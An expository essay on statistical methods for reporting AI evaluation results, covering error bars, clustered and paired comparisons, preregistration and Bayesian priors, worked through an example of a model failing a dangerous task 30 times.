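# Statistical methods for reporting AI evaluation results, and who should decide which are acceptable

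## What an evaluation result claims and where statistics enters

An AI evaluation is a scored test of an AI model's capabilities or safety. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Others test the model as an agent. Evaluators give it a goal and some tools, such as a command line, and check whether it reaches the goal. Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat such results as their main evidence.

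The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attack two simulated company networks, ten times each. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the model completed the first attack in 6 of its 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3. Nobody disputes counts like these, but a government or a network owner wants to know how often the model would succeed in the next hundred attempts, or against a different network of the same kind. Statistics is needed to estimate that from the attempts already made. In a related estimate, AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes, and it limits the claim to tasks resembling those in its own test set.

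### Why a score is a sample

Chance affects a benchmark score through the choice of questions. A benchmark of 100 chemistry questions stands in for all the chemistry questions its makers could have asked, and a model might score higher or lower on a different 100. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, describes the items of any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set.

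Chance also affects the model's answers. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token (a word or part of a word) at random, with probabilities that it computes from the text so far, so it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation in agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, running each combination of model, settings and supporting software ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One coding model scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes the model always pick the most probable token, did not remove the variation, because the hardware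 and software that run the model also introduce small differences. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. Since most papers report a single run, an announced gain of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance, with no improvement in the system.

Variation between runs is a bigger concern on some tests than on others. *Jais 3* (2026) reports running each model in a family of Arabic-centred models three times on each benchmark, with almost 90% of the results varying by less than 1 point. The noisiest benchmark, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions. Variation can also be concentrated in part of a test. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, a mid-range model passed 15 of 32 test points in all five runs, failed one in all five, and gave mixed results on the other 16.

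Repeating the runs averages out random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, which may be larger. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on 37 reasoning questions. Its best estimate places GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. When the analysis accounts for run-to-run variation, the small set of questions and a human sample of only five, the lower bound at 95% confidence is the 86th percentile. Run-to-run variation contributed least to the difference between the two figures.

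### Two accuracies behind one score

An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. The term is useful because people read the same score as an estimate of two different things. Suppose a model gets 78 of 100 questions right and always gives the same answer to the same question. Its *benchmark accuracy*, meaning its performance on the questions in the test, is then exactly 78%. Its *generalized accuracy*, meaning its performance on the wider population of similar questions, is still unknown. The best estimate is 78%, but a different set of 100 questions could have given a different estimate.

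The two terms come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also proposes multilevel models for analysing benchmarks. The difference between the terms affects rankings. If a second model gets 82 of the same 100 questions right, just as consistently, it is certainly better on this test, but it may not be better at the subject. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that real pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

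### The basic terms

A *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value across repeated evaluations with fresh data. For right-or-wrong scores, it is the square root of $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the observed share correct and $n$ is the number of questions. With 78 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22 / 100}$, or about 4.1 percentage points.

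A *confidence interval* is a range made by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 78% plus or minus about 8 points, or 70% to 86%. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests this small. The 95% describes the procedure over many uses, not the probability that this particular range contains the true value, though people often read it that way.

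A *p-value* is the probability, if a stated hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the model's true rate were 70%, it would get 78 or more right in about 5% of such tests, so the p-value for that hypothesis is about 0.05. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis were true. The probability of exactly 78 correct answers is 9.6% if the true rate is 78% and 1.9% if it is 70%.

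None of these numbers is the probability that a hypothesis is true. To calculate that, an analyst needs a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses before taking the data into account. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after taking the data into account. A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. If the analyst starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, the 95% credible interval is roughly 69% to 85%.

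With a hundred answers and a prior that favours no rate over another, the credible interval matches the confidence interval to within a percentage point or so. The distinction can therefore look pedantic, and some practitioners ignore it. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) presents a software package that labels all its ranges confidence intervals "for simplicity", but acknowledges that some are technically credible intervals. The two kinds of interval can differ more when there are few data or the prior is strong.

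### Miller's proposal

Researchers in language processing had complained about weak statistics for years, but the present discussion of AI evaluations mostly starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Miller assumes that the questions in an evaluation are random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The evaluation then estimates the average score over that population, and the ordinary formulas for sampling error apply. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), describes the aim as measuring the underlying skill apart from the "luck of the draw".

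Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the second part. In his example with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread question difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and further repeats can cut it by at most two thirds. He warns against lowering the temperature to get the same effect. In one of his examples, doing so leaves the total variance of a single run unchanged but moves all of it into the part that comes from the choice of questions, which repetition does not reduce.

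The standard error needs a correction when questions come in groups. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. A hundred questions about ten passages therefore provide less information than a hundred questions about a hundred different passages. The *clustered* standard error accounts for this by adding a term for how much the scores within each group vary together. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34. He concludes that the published confidence intervals for Meta's Llama 3 models on such tests are probably too narrow.

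When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Suppose the model with 82 correct answers got 10 questions right that the model with 78 got wrong, and the reverse happened on 6. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4 points plus or minus 11. Pairing the answers gives 4 plus or minus 8, because questions that both models got right or both got wrong drop out of the comparison. Pairing requires no extra data, and it should often help, since Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. The narrower interval still includes zero, so the 4-point lead could be luck.

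His last recommendation is to plan evaluations with *power* in mind, which is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. To detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions under assumptions Miller calls reasonable. On the same assumptions, a 100-question evaluation can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more.

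The weakest assumption here is that the questions were drawn at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling of items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Far more often, the makers picked items to fit a purpose, and 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. An interval for generalized accuracy on such a benchmark accounts for the number of questions but not for any bias in how they were selected. Miller's formulas also leave out grading errors. Many evaluations now have a second model grade the answers, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between such judges adds an error that more questions cannot remove. An interval is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, though it is still worth reporting.

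### How often anyone does this

Leaving it out is nevertheless normal. Of the 445 papers in the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024, and 29 experts coded the papers that remained after screening. Where two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the figure is approximate. The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks and excludes those that companies released without peer review, so it cannot show how often developers attach intervals to the scores they announce with a new model.

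The figure also doesn't show that the other 84% of papers reached wrong conclusions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that many comparisons lack the analysis that a strong claim would need, but that some would have passed it. Others would have failed, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* cites 2026 work that applied Miller's approach to accuracy benchmarks and found that many published gaps between models were within the noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a synthesis of this research, concludes that the tools exist but adoption is uneven.

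### Thirty attempts and no success

The problem is more acute in safety evaluations, where the most welcome result is no successes at all. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls such a record a clean sheet. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring resources or setting up infrastructure without human help, seldom see a complete success, so they have to judge how much the failures show about the model's capabilities.

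We can compare methods directly using an invented case of this kind, in which a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and never succeeds. The parties concerned have agreed that its true success rate must not exceed 10%. "True success rate" means the rate for this model with these tools, prompts and marking rule. Kaur stresses that changing any of them can change the number without changing the model. We have no other data, so we do not know whether the evaluators chose 30 attempts beforehand or stopped there for some other reason.

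A journal that receives a paper on this experiment has to decide whether to publish the claim that the rate is below 10%. A regulator has to decide whether to rely on the result, perhaps by letting the developer release the model. An evaluation body such as AISI might have to certify the model or issue a warning. The harm from a mistake differs among these decisions. Later work can correct a published paper, but a regulator may be unable to recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

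Each of them needs to know whether to accept only an analysis of the 30 attempts that the evaluators fixed in advance, or also a Bayesian or likelihood-based one. People who agree about the mathematics can still disagree about who is entitled to decide which analyses are acceptable. NIST leaves the choice of method to the evaluator, who often works for the company that built the model.

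## What a fixed protocol fixes, and the case for requiring one

A fixed protocol is a plan, settled before anyone sees the results, for what the evaluators will run, when they will stop, how they will analyse the scores and what will count as passing. Guidance for AI evaluators can leave out the statistical half of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group that brings together nine countries and the European Union, defines a protocol as the operational procedures of an evaluation: which items to include, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score its outputs. The statistical half is more familiar in medicine and the social sciences. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, describe the "pre-analysis plans" that researchers write there, which name the main outcome, the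 rules for excluding data, the subgroups to examine and the statistical tests. For the running example, a protocol with both halves might look like this:

| What the protocol settles | A possible entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | How often this model, with these tools, completes the task |
| Tasks | One named task in one named test environment |
| Prompts and settings | Exact prompt, temperature, token limit, safeguards on or off |
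| Number of runs | 30 |
| Stopping rule | Stop after attempt 30, whatever happens before it |
| Exclusions | Repeat an attempt only if the test environment crashes |
| Test | Probability of so few successes if the true rate were 10%, judged at the 5% level |
| Pass mark | No successes |
| Benefit of the doubt | Assume a rate of 10% or more until the data rule it out |

A protocol entry is useful only if a stranger would apply it the way its author meant. Commenting on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *How is preregistration like random sampling and controlled experimentation*, Clyde Schechter recalls a randomised trial whose registered plan contained an ambiguous phrase. A journal reviewer read the phrase differently and accused the team of moving the goalposts, and the team could clear itself only with an older grant proposal. Gelman's team had reduced that risk in a replication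 study by writing the analysis code before it had the data.

### Who holds the plan

A *locked analysis plan* is one that evaluators freeze and keep themselves. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of ways to prompt a language model, reports that its plan was final at 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026. The study gives the file's hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file, so a reader with a copy can check that it matches the frozen plan. But the time of the freeze is recorded only in the researchers' private repository, as they acknowledge, so readers have to take their word that the plan came before the data.

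With *preregistration*, researchers also deposit the plan with an independent registry, which dates and preserves it. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues define preregistration as committing to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes. AI evaluators sometimes use the word more loosely. The International Network calls preregistration best practice, but uses the term to mean that evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. It doesn't mention a registry, so a locked plan would meet its description.

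With a *registered report*, a journal reviews the question, methods and analysis plan before the results exist. If these are sound, it promises to publish the study whatever the results. Chambers (2019), in *The registered reports revolution*, reports that the psychologist-run scheme he proposed at the journal *Cortex* in 2012 had spread to 202 journals by 2019. At *Cortex*, about 90% of the plans that went to in-depth review were accepted, compared with about 10% of ordinary articles. Chambers attributes the difference to reviewers seeing a plan while its flaws can still be corrected.

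### Thirty failures under a fixed test

Suppose the evaluators had settled every entry in the table beforehand. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% fails each attempt with probability 0.9. If the attempts are independent, it fails all 30 with probability

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.042,$$

or about 4.2%. Any higher rate would make 30 failures even less likely. Since 4.2% is below 5%, the evaluators reject the hypothesis that the rate is 10% or more, and the model passes.

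With 28 attempts, a model at the limit has no successes 5.2% of the time, so a model with no successes does not pass. The minimum is 29 attempts only because the conventional cutoff is 5%. A model with one success in 30 attempts would also fail, since a model at the limit has at most one success 18% of the time. A protocol that tolerates one success needs 46 attempts.

The 4.2% also depends on what the evaluators would have done with different results. Gelman describes a p-value as a statement about how you would have analysed the data if they had come out differently. If an evaluator with no exclusion rule would have found fault with any lone success and discarded it, they would pass every model with zero or one success, and a model at the limit would pass 18% of the time. The procedure has this error rate even when there are no successes to discard.

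The verdict on the running example depends on whether anybody fixed the number 30 in advance, which we do not know. If a plan like the one in the table existed, the model passes. If not, the 4.2% rests on an assumption about what the evaluators would have done, and they should defend that assumption to the reader. Gelman compares this to random sampling, noting that people do draw conclusions from samples that aren't random but need extra assumptions.

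### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The last entry in the table matters most. The evaluators could have started from the opposite assumption, that the model's success rate is no more than 10%, and reported a danger only if there were too many successes to attribute to chance. With 30 attempts and the same 5% level, that takes seven successes. If the model succeeded six times, an observed rate of 20%, they would report "no significant danger found". With only one attempt, even a success would not be significant, because a model at the limit succeeds 10% of the time. Placing the burden of proof this way therefore rewards developers for running fewer tests.

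To say that a test has *ruled out* a rate of 10% or more is a much stronger claim. The difference shows in how often models with various true rates would pass a 30-attempt test:

| True success rate | Passes if the test must rule danger out (no successes) | Passes unless the test proves danger (six or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 4% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 61% |

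The strict burden is hard on developers too, because it often fails models that are under the limit. A model at half the limit passes only about one time in five, and even a model at 1% fails about a quarter of the time. In the 46-attempt version, which tolerates one success, a model at 1% passes 92% of the time. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for a larger test.

Statistics cannot settle which burden is right, because the answer depends on the relative harm of releasing a dangerous model and of holding back a safe one. But someone has to choose before the results arrive, or a developer that sees six successes can pick whichever burden suits it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered that interpretation,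 publicly or with a credible third party. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets a similar goal of defining in advance which results would put a model above a capability threshold. AISI also thought the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as "safe". Even a strict pass falls far short of that, because it covers only one task, one set of tools and one limit.

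### The argument for requiring a protocol

The usual case for making protocols compulsory runs as follows:

1. Analysts have many defensible choices.
2. People with a stake in the result will use those choices.
3. Choices made after seeing the data raise the rate of wrong conclusions.
4. A plan fixed beforehand takes the choices away.
5. Journals, regulators and evaluation bodies should therefore require one.

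Nosek and colleagues point out that even the simplest study involves decisions about which observations to exclude, which measures to transform or combine, and which other variables to take into account. Studies that use language models also require choices about prompts, sampling settings and output formats. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) describes researchers rewording prompts until the outputs fit what they already believed, and *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) stresses that an innocent choice among reasonable configurations can also lead to a false conclusion. Both papers are about research that uses models as tools, but anyone who evaluates a model has the same options.

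The claim about interested parties is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct. Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, that a commercial developer could report only the benchmarks on which its system did well, compare it only with weaker rivals, or pick the most flattering analysis. They looked at recent reports from some of the largest developers and found little explanation of why some benchmarks were included and others were not. *GardenBench* (2026) also reports that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively. This evidence establishes that developers have a motive and an opportunity to report selectively, but they disclose so little that it is hard to know how often they do.

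The claim doesn't require dishonesty either. Nosek and colleagues describe researchers who, having seen a result, sincerely remember having predicted it. Most scientists are tempted to find an effect, but a developer that wants to release its model is tempted to find no dangerous capabilities, and the easiest way to do that is to test for them half-heartedly.

#### How much searching costs

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each at the 0.25% level lowers the overall chance to just under 5%. Repeated testing can also produce false reassurance. A developer whose model has a failure rate exactly at the 10% limit could run 20 separate batches of 30 attempts and publish the best one. The chance that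 at least one batch has no failures is 58%.

The 64% assumes independent tests, but twenty reanalyses of the same data usually overlap a good deal, so the true figure is often lower. However, the correction works only if somebody knows how many tests there were. Nosek and colleagues use Gelman and Loken's image of a "garden of forking paths", in which an analyst may run just one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. Nobody can count the tests that might have been run.

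Hitzig and Stegenga argue that searching through analyses until one gives a low p-value, which they call p-hacking, is only sometimes harmful. Proposing a hypothesis after seeing the data does no damage if someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, gets 503 heads and then suggests that the coin is fair. It does a lot if Mary wins the lottery and Joe then claims that it was rigged in her favour. In Bayesian terms, evidence supports a hypothesis when it is more probable under that hypothesis than it was overall. Searching makes it more probable that something striking will turn up whatever the truth is, which weakens the evidence, but it can also turn up a hypothesis that fits the data unusually well, which strengthens it. They show that either effect can be larger. This seems right, and it means that the third step of the argument holds only as a rule of thumb. But a regulator reading a developer's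 report can rarely tell whether the searching was harmful, which is a reason to want a plan even if much searching is harmless.

#### Whether a plan takes the choices away

A good plan can hold researchers to what they decided before seeing their results. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a study of the internal workings of models, fixed its thresholds before taking any measurements and set out in advance what it would claim after each possible outcome. All three first-stage checks failed, and the researchers followed the plan they had written for that outcome.

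However, a plan doesn't constrain researchers who saw the data before writing it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that anyone can run a released model as often as they like, find a configuration that gives the desired answer, and then preregister it as if they hadn't already tested it. They propose registering the analysis with a list of eligible future models, then running it on the first one released.

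To test this, they set out to reach false conclusions. In one task, a model judged whether peer reviews from 2020, which predate public chatbots, were AI-written. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written. In the other task, they used food diaries to manufacture a fall in calorie intake. The team tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the experiment in March 2026, then ran it on six models released afterwards. Across all 20 models, a hack that worked on one model failed on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on the first eligible new model.

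Waiting for the next model suits research that uses a model as a measuring instrument, but not an evaluation of whether a particular model is dangerous. The nearest equivalent there is to fix the protocol before getting access to the model, as the International Network recommends. An outside body can do that easily. A developer has usually been running its model for months, so a plan dated the day before the official test is weak evidence that it chose its methods before seeing results. As a partial safeguard, Carro and colleagues suggest that outsiders review the plan and have the power to require changes. Because even a small change could mean rerunning the study, a team that has already run it secretly risks having to do it again.

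#### From useful to compulsory

Even if the argument so far is right, it doesn't show that gatekeepers should require a fixed protocol. Nosek and colleagues, among the best-known advocates of preregistration, say the theoretical case for it is strong but concede that there is still too little experimental evidence that it improves reproducibility. They cite clinical trials, where the share of positive results dropped sharply after researchers were required to register the main outcome. Chambers reports that registered reports contradict their authors' hypotheses more often than other articles do. This could be because registration reduces bias, but researchers also choose which studies to submit this way, and they may choose the ones they are least sure about.

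Preregistration also has drawbacks. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) sum up their findings in their paper's title, *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow: better science but more work*. In another survey, quoted in slides by Lakens (2025), 62% of 288 researchers had used preregistration, and the main barrier was time. But Carro and colleagues note that AISI uses preregistration partly to speed up its evaluations.

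On this evidence, the case for requiring a fixed protocol is strongest when the party running the test profits from the result and nobody can undo a wrong decision, as with a developer's safety test before releasing a model's weights. Neither condition applies to an academic exploring how a model fails, and a journal would lose something of value if it rejected that work for lacking a fixed protocol.

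### Bad plans, and whether theory could replace them

A plan can commit people to a bad analysis. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a researcher who registers a series of exclusion rules and a promise to stop at the first one that brings the p-value below 0.05. Anyone who reads the plan can see the problem, but registering it doesn't make the result any better. A developer in the running example could register 30 attempts with a lazy prompt and a tight token limit, follow the plan, and record no successes, which would be poor evidence about what a determined user could achieve. Preregistration makes such flaws visible early, when they are easy to fix. That helps only if someone competent reads the plan, which is a reason to require something closer to a registered report than to a plan simply deposited in a registry.

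Szollosi and colleagues make a more fundamental objection to preregistration in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, which was titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best" in an earlier version. They reject advocates' claims that it solves statistical problems such as multiple testing, or that it at least nudges researchers to think harder. In their view, how much researchers can learn from a test depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it. They argue that a strong theory determines which comparisons to make, so researchers don't have to choose among 20 tests, and that preregistration doesn't help researchers improve a weak theory.

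*A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* is a sentence-by-sentence reply by a collaborator of several of the paper's authors. It lists ten points of agreement, including that preregistration doesn't make up for weak theory and that unregistered work can be excellent, but still rejects the paper's conclusion. It points out that astrophysicists have far stronger theories than psychologists, yet still hide the outcomes from their analysts until the analysis is settled. The reply also grants that an ideal Bayesian who assigned a probability to every conceivable hypothesis and then saw all the data wouldn't need preregistration. But real people can't assign all those probabilities, tend to revise their sense of what was plausible after the fact, and see data that others have already filtered.

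For AI evaluations I think the reply wins comfortably.

No theory determines which prompt to use, how many tokens to allow, or how much of a task a model must complete for the attempt to count as a success. Releasing all the data is a more serious alternative to a fixed protocol. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, and outsiders with those logs could try any analysis they liked. But a release contains only the runs that the developer chose to include. *GardenBench* also mentions the risk that published test material ends up in the training data of later models and spoils their scores. Publishing tests of dangerous capabilities may itself be unsafe.

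### Plans that people break

Researchers often depart from their plans. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome. These figures reflect poorly on preregistration, but nobody could have calculated them without the registered plans.

The usual reply is that a departure from the protocol does limited harm if the researchers label it. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a machine-learning study with a registered protocol, planned to keep all results sealed until 60 training runs had finished. Its software instead evaluated each run as it ended, so the researchers could have seen results before they corrected an error in a supporting file and reached their verdict. They report this and concede that the intended protection was lost. *Frontier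 Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, also lists where it departed from its registered analysis. These disclosures let readers decide how much to discount the results.

Hitzig and Stegenga build on this in what they call a "modest defence" of plans that researchers do not strictly follow. Their main case is a study of a governance programme in Sierra Leone by the economists Casey, Glennerster and Miguel. The team wrote down three hypotheses before the programme began in 2005, added eight after it ended in 2009 but before analysing the data, and added a twelfth while writing the article. They told readers which hypotheses came from which stage. Someone who knows the original plan can compare it with the final hypotheses and get some idea of how much searching took place, whereas without a plan there is no upper limit on how much there could have been.

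Hitzig and Stegenga also admit that researchers could write plans for show and disclose only some of their departures. Their defence suits journals better than regulators, because a reader can partly believe a paper, but a regulator must either allow the model's release or refuse it. A protocol for a pass-or-fail decision should therefore state in advance which departures are tolerable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for this, along with the evaluators' hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules. In the running example, repeating an attempt after a crash might be acceptable, while a change to the pass mark would require 30 new attempts.

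### Looking for a model's best performance

The objection most specific to AI is that evaluators have to learn as they go. A test for dangerous capabilities is supposed to show what the model could do for a skilled and determined user. Evaluators find that out by trying different prompts, tools and settings and studying the failures, a process called *capability elicitation*. A protocol that committed them to their first prompt would probably underestimate the model.

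Evaluators can instead fix the search procedure and keep the final test separate. The International Network suggests using two to five test items for free experimentation, 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. Evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect. AISI separates its tasks in a similar way, because tuning and testing on the same tasks can make a model look more capable than it is.

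The running example has only one task, so there are no items to set aside. The evaluators could still tune the prompt on some early attempts, freeze it, and count only the next 30. The 4.2% would then apply to the frozen prompt, but not to prompts that nobody tried. Picking the prompt with the most successes tends to exaggerate the danger, which errs on the side of caution. The greater risk for a safety claim is that the evaluators stop searching too soon. A protocol for this kind of test should set a minimum for the search, such as a budget, a number of distinct approaches and the expertise of the people involved. How large that minimum should be is a matter of judgement. AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a system as a well-motivated actor could.

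### A fixed plan need not be a standard one

These arguments apply to Bayesian analyses as well as to p-values. When a commenter asked Gelman what he thought about registering a prior, he answered that his team had registered "the whole thing: data, data model, prior distribution, computation". Pfizer and BioNTech also planned a Bayesian analysis in advance for their Covid-19 vaccine trial. The protocol for the running example could name a prior and specify that the model passes if the posterior probability of a rate below 10% exceeds 95%. Registering the prior addresses a common complaint about Bayesian methods, that an analyst can choose the prior after seeing which one gives the desired result.

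Analyses are also often standard but not fixed in advance. An analyst can run a textbook test after trying 19 others, and using a familiar method does not correct for the earlier attempts. A regulator can therefore require a plan without requiring a p-value, but it will then need someone who can judge whether the registered prior was reasonable.

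## Bayesian and multilevel analysis of evaluation results

Suppose the evaluators register the Bayesian rule from the end of the previous section, under which the model passes if the posterior probability of a rate above 10% is less than 5%. They then observe 30 failures. With so little data, whether the model passes depends heavily on the prior.

### Thirty failures and a uniform prior

Analysts usually describe their beliefs about a success rate with a *beta distribution*, a family of curves over rates from 0% to 100%. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, set the shape, and the average rate under Beta(a, b) is $a/(a+b)$. The family is popular because updating it takes only addition. After $r$ successes in $n$ attempts, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) studies events that could happen but haven't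 yet, and treats the prior as an imaginary record of $a$ events in $a+b$ trials, which the real trials extend.

For the running example the steps are:

1. The evaluators start with Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible.
2. They add no successes to the first number and 30 failures to the second, which gives the posterior Beta(1, 31).
3. The density of this posterior at a rate $p$ is $31(1-p)^{30}$, so the probability of a rate above 10% is

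$$\int_{0.1}^{1} 31(1-p)^{30}\,dp = 0.9^{31} \approx 0.038.$$

4. Since 3.8% is below 5%, the model passes.

Under the same posterior, the rate is below 9.2% with 95% probability. The fixed test in the previous section corresponds to a 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5%. A common shortcut, the Rule of Three, puts the limit at $3/n$, or 10% here. The agreement depends on the uniform prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among the common priors meant to express no information, only the uniform prior and one named after Zellner conform to the rule.

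A posterior can also be used to predict future results. With Beta(1, 31), the probability that the next 30 attempts all fail is 31/61, so there is a 49% chance of at least one success. A regulator who hears only that the model passed, with a 3.8% risk of being over the limit, might not expect a success to be that likely.

### Other priors, other verdicts

The table repeats the calculation for four more priors.

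| Prior | What it stands for | Probability of a rate above 10% after 30 failures | 95% upper limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | The Jeffreys prior, another attempt to express no information | 1.2% | 6.2% | Pass |
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate equally plausible | 3.8% | 9.2% | Pass |
| Beta(2, 8) | Two successes in ten earlier attempts | 8.8% | 11.6% | Fail |
| Beta(1, 11) | Uniform, plus 100 earlier failures at a tenth of full weight | 1.3% | 7.0% | Pass |
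| Beta(1, 101) | Uniform, plus 100 earlier failures at full weight | 0.0001% | 2.3% | Pass |

Beta(2, 8) is the pessimistic choice, since a model would need 37 failures in a row to pass under it, compared with 28 under the uniform prior. This is so even though Beta(2, 8) gives a 77% probability to rates above 10% before the test, while the uniform prior gives 90%. The uniform prior spreads most of that 90% over rates like 50% or 80%, which 30 failures rule out almost completely. Beta(2, 8) puts a third of its probability on rates between 10% and 20%, which are much harder to rule out.

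A developer might propose the prior in the last row, which adds its model's 100 failures in internal tests to a uniform prior. The resulting prior puts the chance of a rate above 10% at about 1 in 40,000, so the model passes before the first official attempt. It would still pass with seven successes in the 30 attempts, which counted as significant evidence of danger in the previous section even with the burden of proof on the evaluators.

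If those 100 failures are genuine and comparable, the analysis should count them. If the developer ran them with a less careful prompt, they are weak evidence about the official test. Beta(1, 11) is a compromise, but the 30 new attempts can't determine whether an earlier failure should count fully, for a tenth or not at all, so whoever chooses the prior can determine the verdict.

A "no information" prior doesn't avoid the problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback tried the symmetric priors Beta(a, a), with $a$ from just above 0 up to 1. After 20 trials without an event, the 95% upper limit ranged from nearly zero to 13.3%, depending on $a$. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective. They add that these priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which few people would believe of a rare event.

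They prefer priors built from real knowledge. In one example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The Rule of Three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent is known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. They then vary the prior's weight from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, and the limit never rises above 0.4%.

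AI evaluators seldom have a comparison as good as the old contrast agent. The previous model may have been much weaker at the task, in which case its failures are a poor guide to the new model's. Optimistic assumptions about rates near zero need particular care. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly sampled answers to the same query, significantly more queries eventually produced a harmful answer, which means that for many queries the probability of harm is low but not zero.

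### Learning the prior from other tasks

A prior can also come from data. Suppose the evaluators had run the same model on 50 similar tasks, and its true success rates on them averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A Beta(2, 8) prior matches that mean and standard deviation. The estimate for the new task is then 2/40, or 5%, which lies between the 0% observed on the task and the 20% average elsewhere. Combining the two sources this way is called *partial pooling*. After only 5 failures the estimate would be 13%, and after 300 it would be 0.6%, because the other tasks affect the estimate less as the new task gets more data.

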